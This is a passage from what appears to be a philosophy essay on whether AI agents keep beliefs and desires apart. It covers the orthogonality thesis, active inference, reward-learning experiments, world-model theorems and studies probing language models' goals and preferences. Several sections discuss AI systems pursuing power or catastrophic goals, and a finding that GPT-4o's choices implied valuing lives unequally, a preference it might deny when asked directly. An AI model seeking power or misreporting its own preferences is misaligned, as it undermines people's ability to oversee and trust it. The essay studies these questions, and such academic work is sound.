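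Armstrong adds that a powerful being might threaten to destroy everyone unless the society designs the machine, while promising that nobody will ever use it. People whose moral beliefs motivate them could then work on the design with a clear conscience, so the argument doesn't require the designers to be motivated in the way Hume described. An opponent can still insist that any machine clever enough to pursue *G* well would come to see that *G* was bad and stop. Armstrong has not ruled this out, but his opponent now has to explain why nobody could design a machine that wouldn't do this.

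Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* has a simpler argument. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. We would presumably stop before destroying the world for money, but not because we could no longer plan further.

Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine whose goal is to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will not achieve much. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which each is possible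 in some environment. Bostrom mentions an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it. If no agent could prosper without adopting such a goal, some combinations would not last in that environment, but they might in another.

### What is possible and what is likely

Most opponents of Hume can therefore accept Bostrom's thesis. They think moral beliefs can motivate, but they need not think that these beliefs always override other motives or that every good planner has them. Only someone who accepts both claims has to say that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible.

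People who worry about AI usually want to claim that dangerous goals are likely, not just possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that they move from possibility to likelihood without justification, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom was careful to note that his thesis doesn't show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Hume alongside the thesis and warns that good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. This follows if "automatically" means "inevitably". But while Hume's theory allows intelligence to be combined with good or bad goals, it doesn't establish how often good goals will emerge.

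A Humean could expect almost every trained machine to be kind because its makers will train it to want to be, while an opponent of Hume could expect most of them to be ruthless because they will imitate moral talk without forming moral beliefs. We need evidence about how machines acquire their goals to decide which outcome is more likely.

Dung discusses a psychological argument from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton takes psychopaths' cognitive deficits to suggest that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected with learning in general. If so, a highly intelligent machine might have moral abilities that would be hard to remove. Dung replies that having an ability is different from having a goal, and that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward chosen by its designers, seems to work with almost any reward. He leaves open whether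 a machine trained on an arbitrary reward could learn the full range of a superintelligence's skills.

Two works from 2026 draw on evolution but reach different conclusions. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that arbitrary goals are logically possible, but argues that competition would favour machines whose goals lead them to value intelligence and keep their options open. Such machines might still not be good for us. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between knowledge and values, which decision theory takes for granted. This is a fair warning against inferring the structure of real minds from the formula for expected utility. But the possibility of a paperclip maximiser requires only that some machine could have this separation, even if evolved minds do not.

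*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a modest conclusion from the thesis. If most goals would lead an agent to seek power, then before releasing an agent, however intelligent, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls for positive evidence that AI systems will have catastrophic goals. It argues that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require. It also points out that current language models can easily explain why the mistakes in these cases are mistakes. On Dung's view, this is evidence that the models understand the mistakes, but not evidence that they want to avoid them.

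Even a superintelligence that did what was right might not do what we want. *Against Coercion* argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers liked them. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes a scenario in which machines discover some higher purpose and conclude that human beings don't matter. If reason leads to that conclusion, making a machine rational enough to understand us might leave us worse off than leaving it alone.

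Danaher has some sympathy for the motivating belief objection, but he thinks it is so uncertain, and the danger so great, that we should act as if the orthogonality thesis were true. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* treats uncertainty as more reassuring. Its author is 85% confident in moral realism and thinks there is an even chance that we should ignore the alternative, because nothing would matter if realism were false. That leaves a chance of only 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 that realism is false and we still have to worry about it. But moral realism is only part of step 1. Suppose that, if realism is true, there is a 0.3 chance that moral truths would govern what every superintelligence does. The chance that they would protect us from a paperclip maximiser is then 0.85 × 0.3, or about 0.26.

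## Active inference: agents whose desires are written as expectations (2009 to the present)

Bostrom allowed that a machine might have nothing like human beliefs and desires. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston had already begun to argue that human brains do not need separate desires. His theory, active inference, describes an agent that only tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses. Philosophers usually discuss it under the broader name "predictive processing".

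An agent that predicts a warm room but feels cold can either change its prediction or light the stove. A prediction of warmth that it does not revise therefore works much like a desire for warmth. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) concluded in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that they could produce adaptive behaviour without any notion of "reward, value or utility".

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the optimistic version, predictions of good outcomes that resist revision drive action. In the preference version, which dates from 2015, the agent compares plans by how well their likely results match a separate list of preferred outcomes.

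### A stubborn prediction of warmth

Suppose an agent predicts that its room is at 21 degrees, but the thermometer reads 15. In the optimistic version, it minimises a quantity called free energy. This is never lower than the agent's surprise, which is greater the less probable its model makes what it senses. In this simple case free energy is, apart from a constant,

F = (*x* − *m*)² / 2*v* + (*y* − *x*)² / 2*w*

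where *m* is the predicted temperature, *y* is the reading and *x* is the agent's estimate of the true temperature. The variances *v* and *w* measure how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. The inverse of a variance is its precision.

The agent can lower F by changing its estimate *x*, which is perception, or by changing the room, and therefore the reading *y*, which is action. The best estimate lies *v*/(*v* + *w*) of the way from the prediction to the reading, as in the boat's Kalman filter. The agent then acts to close the remaining gap between its estimate and the reading.

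| | Variance of prediction | Variance of reading | Estimate | Gap left for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded agent | 4 | 1 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| Stubborn agent | 0.01 | 1 | 20.94 | 5.94 |

The open-minded agent largely accepts that the room is cold. The stubborn agent hardly changes its estimate, so it is driven much more strongly to light the stove.

Friston and his co-authors tested the idea on a standard problem in which a car must park on a hill too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite hill first to gain speed. They first put the agent in a training world where extra forces carried the car along this route. For 16 trials the agent took no action and learned to expect the journey. The researchers then removed the forces, switched off learning and let the agent act. Its expectations were now false, but its actions made them true, and it parked the car. It also countered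 a strong wind, which it did not perceive because it did not expect any.

The agent had no reward signal, but the researchers had chosen the parking place and built a training world that delivered the car there. They also had to turn learning off after training so that new evidence would not change the agent's expectation. Otherwise, the agent might have learned that cars in its new world roll to the bottom of the valley.

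When the researchers lowered the precision of the agent's expectations, the car first moved hesitantly, then wavered in the valley, and finally stopped working against gravity. They suggested that dopamine might encode precision, which would explain why people with Parkinson's disease find it hard to move. Schroeder took the same disease as evidence that action depends on desire, so the disease does not favour either view.

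The best-known objection is the dark room problem. If agents want to avoid surprise, why don't they sit in a dark, silent room for ever? Friston and colleagues replied that agents do something like this when they go to bed, but that an agent who stayed there would eventually become dehydrated, which is a surprising state for a creature of its kind. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone worried that such answers are trivial, since they nearly amount to the claim that animals leave dark rooms because they predict that they will. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), argues that predictive models' solutions either misdescribe behaviour or need too much computation.

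### One state with two jobs

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answered Sun and Firestone by accepting that there is "no essential difference" between desires and beliefs. On their view, direction of fit is a matter of degree, and precision determines it. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than her body's expectation of food. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may work hard to make this true. If she discovers that she isn't very good, she may lower her expectations instead, so that her view of herself, which had worked as a goal, becomes more like a belief.

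Such a state is a besire. Smith argued that besires of this kind are incoherent, because the same perception would tend both to end the state and to leave it in place. Precision removes the contradiction by letting the agent partly revise its prediction and partly act to fulfil it. But the more strongly a prediction drives action, the less it responds to evidence.

Yon, Heyes and Press base their main objection on this trade-off in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020). They argue that one state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. According to the theory, I reach for the mug by predicting that my hand is already there and giving less weight to the sensations that contradict this. Yet if something knocks my arm on the way, I can notice and correct the movement. They accept that some levels of the nervous system may not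 distinguish beliefs from desires, but doubt that this is true of all levels.

They also cite drug users who feel a strong compulsion to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy. This is weaker evidence, because a defender can say that the user predicts both that she will take the drug and that she won't enjoy it. The reaching example is harder to explain this way, because both states concern where the hand is.

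A prediction that ignores evidence can still be a belief, since Nicole believed in God despite what she took to be evidence against it. A better test is whether the agent relies on the prediction for other purposes. Suppose the stubborn agent's house is freezing, but its estimate is still close to 21 degrees. If it believes the estimate, it will not bother to protect the pipes from frost. If it protects them and uses the estimate only to decide when to light the stove, the estimate is a target, and we have no reason to call it a belief.

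*A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), also by Klein, draws on Lewis's view that any values can be combined with any credences. Junker and colleagues explain the argument with a woman who predicts that she will drink water when she is thirsty. For this prediction to make her drink, she must not treat a long day without water as evidence against it. But she should revise it when she learns that the water is contaminated. She could predict that she will drink unless the water is contaminated, but she would need similar exceptions for every other situation she might face. A Humean can simply say that she now prefers bottled drinks to tap water and that her other beliefs are unchanged.

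The philosopher Andy Clark replies that desires are predictions of what we would observe if we acted, and that the most precise ones determine what we do. This explains how one prediction can override another. But the precision of "I will drink" must then fall when drinking stops being worthwhile, so something has to track what is worthwhile. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* (2024) suggests that feelings help adjust precision, so that we experience our surroundings as inviting us to act. A Humean like Sinhababu could welcome this, since he thinks desires affect our feelings and direct our attention.

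Defenders of active inference think that ordinary explanations by desire are empty. Saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable, for example, explains little. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* makes a similar complaint about utility functions, which describe what an agent prefers without explaining where the preferences come from. But saying that people expect to be charitable explains just as little until someone explains the expectation. Van de Cruys and his co-authors mention inherited bodily needs, habit and the influence of parents and peers, but a Humean can use all of these to explain desires.

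### Deciding as predicting

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, defends a similar reduction on philosophical grounds. He proposes that deciding what to do is predicting what we will do. For example, I might infer that I will retire one day from my beliefs that retirement brings leisure and that I tend to do things that bring leisure. I first predict which end I will pursue, using a lifetime of evidence about what I and other people pursue for its own sake. I then infer which action of mine would be the most likely cause of that end. The resulting beliefs are my intentions. David Velleman had also identified intentions with predictions but kept desires as a separate kind of state, whereas Ratoff reduces desires to beliefs too.

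For Ratoff, evidence about my future behaviour can be a reason for action only if it is about the ends I will pursue or the means I will take to them. I may have good evidence that I will offend my host at a party, for example, but this is no reason to offend him.

One difficulty is that either of two incompatible predictions could come true if I made it. Predicting that I will stand up could make me stand up, and predicting that I will stay in my chair could make me stay. I would be right either way, so the aim of predicting accurately gives me no reason to prefer one prediction to the other. Ratoff can say that my past behaviour makes one prediction more reasonable, but then it is hard to see how a woman who has always pursued money could decide to give it up. She could look at how other people live, but she would still need something to make their example count for more than her own history,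 and a Humean will say that this is a new desire.

Ratoff claims his view gives us some reasons to be moral that do not depend on our desires. If those reasons consist of evidence that people pursue each other's well-being, someone who has lived only among cruel people would seem to have much less reason to be kind. Similarly, in the optimistic version of active inference, an agent that correctly judges an act to be good will not do it unless it also predicts, with enough precision, that it will do so. Both theories remove separate desires without showing that knowing what is good must motivate anyone.

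### Scoring plans by expected free energy

In the preference version, an agent chooses between plans by calculating the expected free energy of each one:

G(π) = −Σ Q(*o* | π) × ln C(*o*) − I(π)

Here π is a plan and *o* is an outcome that the agent might observe. Q(*o* | π) is its credence that *o* will follow if it carries out the plan. C(*o*) is the preferred probability of *o*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all the possible outcomes. I(π) is the information that the agent expects to gain:

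I(π) = Σ Q(*o* | π) × Σ Q(*s* | *o*, π) × ln [Q(*s* | *o*, π) / Q(*s* | π)]

where *s* is a state of the world that the agent can't observe directly. The expression in square brackets compares its credence in *s* after seeing the outcome with its credence before. The lower a plan's expected free energy, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

Suppose the preferred probabilities are 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold, and neither of two plans offers any information. If the first plan gives warmth 80% of the time, its score, −G, is

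0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.545

A plan that gives warmth half the time scores about −1.204, so the agent chooses the first plan. Expected utility gives the same ranking if the utility of each outcome is ln C(*o*). Certain warmth would score higher than both plans, at −0.105, so the agent would prefer to be warm all the time even though its preferred probability of warmth is 0.9. *Federated inference and belief sharing* lists expected utility among the special cases of expected free energy.

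We can also convert utilities into preferred probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each utility and dividing the results by their total. These probabilities rank such plans in the same order as the utilities do, so writing desires as probabilities doesn't limit what an agent can want. Ramsey's successors had already shown that two probability functions can represent an agent's preferences.

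The information term does make a difference. Suppose the first plan is to use an old stove that fails at random, so using it teaches the agent nothing. The second is to try a new stove that either always works or never does, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Trying it once will tell the agent which is true, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.693.

| Preferred probability of warmth | Stove | Score for warmth | Information | Total |
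|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Old | −0.545 | 0 | −0.545 |
| 0.9 | New | −1.204 | 0.693 | −0.511 |
| 0.988 | Old | −0.891 | 0 | −0.891 |
| 0.988 | New | −2.209 | 0.693 | −1.516 |

With the original preferences, the agent tries the new stove. In the last two rows, the difference in utility between warm and cold is twice as large, and the agent goes back to the old stove. Doubling every utility doesn't affect an agent's choices in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but here it changes how much warmth the agent will risk for information.

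The agent that feared the tiger listened only because the growls would help it choose a door. The agent with the stoves would try the new stove even on its last night in the house, when it could never use what it learned. A Humean can call this motive curiosity, a desire to know.

### Has desire disappeared?

*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) still described optimal behaviour as "quintessentially belief based". In the example, though, the agent's credence that the new stove will bring warmth is 0.5, while its preferred probability of warmth is 0.9. If both numbers were credences in the same outcome of the same plan, they would be inconsistent. The agent is consistent, so the preferred probability is not an ordinary credence. This also explains how the agent can notice that it is cold and still prefer warmth.

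Junker and his co-authors reach the same conclusion from the way researchers build these agents. An agent has one table, A, for what it will observe in each state of the world, another, B, for how its actions change that state, and a third, C, for the outcomes it prefers. An agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue learns to expect blue, but C stays the same, so it still prefers red. Friston's followers call the contents of C "prior beliefs", but in this theory a "belief" is any probability distribution, whatever its role in the agent.

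The distinction would disappear if the agent learned its preferences in the same way as its beliefs. Noor Sajid and colleagues tried this in 2021, with agents that came to prefer whatever they observed most often. Junker and his co-authors compare such an agent to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he likes spaghetti. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. To avoid this, the agent needs to learn C in a different way from its beliefs, as a Humean would expect.

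Some of the theory's supporters now agree. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, write that the theory "explicitly preserves" the division between beliefs and desires, and call it "aligned with Humean and Davidsonian theories". Friston is a co-author. Six years earlier, he signed the letter that found no essential difference.

Friston holds that anything that keeps itself in existence appears to minimise free energy, which, as Yon and colleagues note, covers bacteria and birch trees. One could still argue from this that desires are unreal at a deeper level. But if the claim means only that we can describe such things *as if* they minimised free energy, it resembles a representation theorem. It doesn't determine what parts they have inside, so some of them may have desires.

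### Agents built this way

Wilson and colleagues demonstrate their Humean reading with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. It can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. The agent looks only one step ahead, so it can't work out that the cue will help it find the cheese, but it visits the cue anyway because of the information term.

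*AXIOM* (2025) tested a more capable agent on ten simple video games. The agent learns a model of the objects on the screen and how they move, then picks the plan with the best combination of predicted reward and information. After 10,000 steps in each game, it had a higher average score in six games than two strong reinforcement-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3. It tied with the better of them in two games and was behind both in the other two. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

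The information term contributed less than the theory might lead us to expect. When the researchers removed it, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, though several of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs. In the game Bounce, the term raised the average from 8 to 27. In others, it led the agent into situations that were informative but lost it points. The success of *AXIOM* therefore seems to come mainly from its world model. It is not evidence that an agent can do without rewards, because the games supplied them.

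Other results are respectable but hard to compare. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference agents often do about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard tests, and that most of these agents rely on a learned world model. *JAXbounce* (2026), which introduces a game like Pong, points out that researchers have had no common test for agents that handle continuous quantities such as position and speed.

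Outside a game, someone still has to decide what goes into C. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that researchers have largely overlooked this question, and compares four grid-world agents whose preferences are specified in different ways. An engineer who wants a robot to keep a house warm must choose how strongly it should prefer warmth to cold, just as she would when writing a utility function.

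## Whether trained networks keep beliefs and desires apart (2015 to the present)

An engineer who builds an active inference agent knows where its preferences are because she wrote them into a table. A trained neural network has no such table. It consists of many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together until the network's outputs score well. What the network has learned about the world and what it tends to pursue may depend on the same weights, and none of the weights is labeled. Only experiments can show whether such a network has separate beliefs and desires.

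Whether a trained network keeps beliefs and desires separate may depend on what we mean by "separate". They are separate in an agent's behaviour if it adjusts at once when only its desires change, without relearning any facts. They are separate in its representations if one pattern of internal activity tracks the facts, another tracks what the agent is pursuing, and we can alter either one alone. They are separate in its architecture if a different part handles each, like the filter and the controller on the boat. A network could behave as if its beliefs and desires were separate without having a part for each.

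### Making a reward worthless

Psychologists met the same problem in rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and believe that the lever delivers it, or it may just have a habit of pressing. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Outcome devaluation addresses this by changing what the animal wants without changing what it has learned about the lever.

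*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the standard experiment. Rats learn, in separate sessions, to press one lever for food pellets and another for sucrose solution. The experimenter then lets them have their fill of one of these, say the pellets, and offers both levers together, with neither delivering anything. The rats typically press the sucrose lever more. Since no pellets come out during the test, the rats can't learn by pressing that pellets have become less appealing, so they must be combining what they know about each lever with what they want now.

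A companion test changes the belief but not the desire. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes this test, contingency degradation, in which the experimenter starts to deliver the reward whether or not the animal presses. The animal then presses less, although the reward is the same as before.

Animals don't always pass these tests. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reports that after extensive training, rats tend to keep pressing for food they no longer want. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that has learned that a light signals food, and pecks at the light. If the experimenter then withholds the food whenever the bird pecks, the light stops signalling food and the pecking dies out. The food then returns, the light signals food again, and the bird goes back to pecking. This cycle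 can continue indefinitely, whereas a bird that wanted the food and believed that pecking prevented it would stop for good.

Heyes and Dickinson think we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show the two interacting rationally. They add that a failed test is not conclusive, because the experimenter may not have changed the desire she meant to change. For example, rats that learned to press for sucrose solution while hungry press differently when thirsty only if they have previously tasted the solution while thirsty. The other rats may not yet know what the solution is worth to them when thirsty, so they may not be acting from habit.

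### Three ways to learn

The same tests distinguish three ways a machine can learn from rewards. The simplest learner stores one number for each action, called an action value, which estimates all the reward that will follow. It adjusts this number as rewards arrive.

Another learner stores predicted outcomes, which researchers call successor features, and keeps the current worth of each outcome separately. It multiplies the two when it has to choose:

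Q(*a*) = Σ ψᵢ(*a*) × *w*ᵢ

Here ψᵢ(*a*) is how much of outcome *i* the learner expects after action *a*, *w*ᵢ is what that outcome is worth now, and Q(*a*) is the resulting value of the action. A planner stores only what each step leads to and what each outcome is worth, and works out the rest when it chooses.

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues designed an experiment that tells all three apart. We can picture it as a building with two front doors. The red door opens onto a red corridor that ends at a box containing $10, and the blue door opens onto a blue corridor that ends at a box containing $1. After learning this, the agent spends some time in the corridors without going through the front doors, and discovers a change. In one version, someone has swapped the money in the boxes. In the other, someone has swapped where the corridors lead, so the red corridor now ends at the $1 box.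 When the agent returns to the front doors, it should choose blue in both versions.

| What the learner stores | Red and blue after the money moves | Choice | Red and blue after the corridors change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 10 and 1 | Red | 10 and 1 | Red |
| Predicted outcomes | 1 and 10 | Blue | 10 and 1 | Red |
| Single steps (the planner) | 1 and 10 | Blue | 1 and 10 | Blue |

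The learner with action values fails both times. Its value of 10 for the red door combines what lies behind the door with what that is worth, so it can't correct either one separately. It has to go through the door again and receive less reward than it predicted. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that a planner can choose correctly on its first attempt, which this learner generally can't do however fast it learns.

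The planner, which is the utility-plus-world-model agent, behaves as the Humean theory predicts, since a change in either part changes its choice. The learner with predicted outcomes also behaves this way when only the money moves, because it still knows which box the red door leads to and now values that box less. When the corridors change, it fails because it has stored where the red door leads but not the steps in between. Learning about the corridor therefore doesn't correct its belief about where the door leads, even though its desires are up to date.

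This learner also mixes the two in a less obvious way. Its predictions depend on how it behaved while it was learning, which depended on what it wanted. Suppose the red door leads to a corridor that forks, with $10 in the left-hand box and nothing in the right-hand one, so the agent learns always to turn left. The blue door leads to $12. The agent then discovers, while in the corridor, that the right-hand box now contains $50. It updates the reward for that box but still predicts that it will turn left, so it values the red door at 1 × 10 + 0 × 50 = 10 and chooses blue. A planner would choose red and collect the $50.

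People show signs of both methods. Carvalho and colleagues report that Momennejad's participants adjusted to both kinds of change, as planners would, but did significantly better when only the rewards had changed. They also did worse in a version that resembled the forked corridor. The contrast is sharper in artificial learners. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), researchers moved a reward and found that agents that stored predicted outcomes adapted within a few episodes, while agents that stored action values kept going to the old location, which made them less likely to find the new one.

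Even if an agent passes the test, we still don't know how it works inside. Russek and colleagues describe a learner that stores action values and replays past experiences when it isn't acting. After its visit to the corridors, it could replay walking through the red door, remember that the corridor is now worth only $1, and lower the door's value before it next has to choose. With enough replay, it would choose like a planner.

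### Beliefs in a network that only predicts

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for credences inside transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by processes whose hidden workings they knew.

One simple process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. Suppose an observer knows this pattern but not where in the cycle the sequence began. If she sees 0 and then 1, she knows that the next digit is the random one. If she sees 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases she thinks the next digit has a one-half probability of being 1. But her beliefs differ, because in the first case she also knows that the digit after next will be 0.

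The researchers tested whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol keeps this distinction, even though the task may not seem to require it. They calculated an ideal observer's credences after every sequence, using the same rule as the agent listening for the tiger. They then looked for a linear formula that would turn the network's internal activity into those credences.

For a process with three hidden states, the possible credences form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, and the researchers found the same fractal in the network. It appeared gradually during training. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which credences went with which sequences, so the method doesn't find the fractal regardless of the data.

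Another process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between the ideal observer's beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. The R² for next-symbol predictions was only 0.31. This suggests that the network tracked more than the next symbol, because otherwise it should have treated belief states with the same prediction alike.

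This is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce something very like credences. It can't show that a network keeps its credences separate from its desires, because these networks had no goals. They also learned from tiny artificial processes, and even in these simple cases, reading a credence off a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

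An agent needs to predict what its actions would do, as well as have credences about the present state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains surprisingly ambiguous, since it covers video generators and learned simulators as well as models of how actions change things. Richens, Abel and colleagues use it in the last sense in *General agents contain world models* (2025), where they prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain such a model, however its makers built or trained it.

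Their proof shows how to extract the model by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose pressing a sticky button opens a gate 30% of the time, and we want to know whether an agent has learned this. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the gate open at most *k* times in the next 100 presses, or raise its right arm and have the gate open more than *k* times. A competent agent will raise its left arm if *k* is 50 and its right arm if *k* is 10. We can try different values of *k* to find where it switches, which should be at about 30.

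This is very close to Ramsey's use of gambles to measure credences, but Richens and colleagues don't have to measure desires as well, because they give the agent its goals. They describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a model and a goal, other methods infer a goal from a policy and a model, and theirs infers the model from a policy and its goals.

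The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to some state, the error in our estimate of it is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

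For a probability of 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps. The limit is the same for an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, but at goals of up to 201 steps, because 200 × 0.25 is also 50. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore know a lot about its world if it can pursue long enough goals.

The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer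 goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that an agent can't avoid learning a model by choosing at random if it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent. The model we can recover from such an agent is less accurate, however. Cifuentes also extended the result to environments that the agent can't fully see, and to agents that can handle a smaller range of goals.

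The theorem comes closer than Savage's to showing that an agent has beliefs, because the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones. But it assumes desires, the other half of the Humean picture, because it starts with an agent that will pursue whatever goal we give it. It shows that an agent with interchangeable goals needs a world model, but leaves open whether a network trained for one fixed purpose has one. Richens and colleagues also point out that they haven't shown that an agent uses its model, for example to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions.

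### A language model looking for a square

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared what OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B seemed to believe with what it did. The model was given a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but it often missed walls.

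They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its apparent map. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of its moves were the best available on the real grid. Of the mistakes, 58% would have been the best available moves on the decoded map. These mistakes look like the detective's in Anscombe's example rather than the shopper's, since the model was heading for the goal but seemed to be wrong about where things were.

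I suspect this figure makes the map look more accurate than it is. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to its goal, so some mistakes will match even a bad map by chance. The share of mistakes that were correct moves on the decoded map was 88% in the most open grids where the model made any mistakes, and 37% in the mazes, where chance matches are less likely. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

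The researchers had little success when they tried to change the map. They replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Changing a single layer where the probe could read the map had no effect. The model may store the same information in many places, or it may not use the copy that the probe found.

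Another of their experiments resembles outcome devaluation. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. In other grids there was no door, so the key was worthless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In these grids, 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games, and that its instructions didn't fully suppress this association.

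Like the overtrained rat, the model sometimes pursued a key that was no longer useful. But it ignored the key in most runs, so its behaviour largely fits the Humean theory. We can't tell from the lapses alone whether it was drawn to keys for their own sake or wrongly believed that this one might be useful. We could ask the model what the key was for in the runs where it took the key, though its answer might not be the real explanation.

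### What language models prefer

A goal in a prompt acts as a temporary desire, but language models may also have preferences of their own, which they acquire in training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 models over 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

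The models didn't always give the same answer, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the average for *x* is 1 higher than for *y* and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

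Larger models were more coherent. They rarely had circular preferences, and for the largest models the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular was below 1%. Simple probes could also predict utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

The most interesting results on the separation of belief and desire concern uncertain events. The researchers compared the utility a model assigned to the news that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election with the utilities it assigned to a win by each possible candidate. In larger models, the utility of such news came closer to the value Jeffrey's formula requires, which is the average over the candidates, weighted by how likely each was. The prompt didn't state any probabilities, so a model could do this only by using its own expectations.

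In a related test, larger models more consistently valued situations according to how good or bad their likely outcomes were. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities in the calculation. The models' preferences about means therefore seem to depend sometimes on their information about causes, just as my wish to walk to the market depends on my belief that it sells fruit.

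But these results don't establish that a model has separate states for its credences and its utilities. Clara and Daniel had the same preferences about everything, and both satisfied Jeffrey's formula. A model might also have absorbed ready-made opinions of both the party and each candidate from its training text, and it would be roughly consistent if the people who wrote the text were. The probes improve on a purely behavioural measure, but they show only that the information can be read from the model.

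It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. The researchers presented each pair of options in both orders, so a model that always chose the option labelled "A" would pick each outcome half the time and appear indifferent. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. That is well short of always, and the questions tested only what the models said they would do.

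Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. These figures fit two descriptions. A Humean could say that the model has the right moral belief without the matching desire, and someone who agrees with McDowell could say that it hasn't really grasped that lives matter equally.

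### Changing what a model pursues

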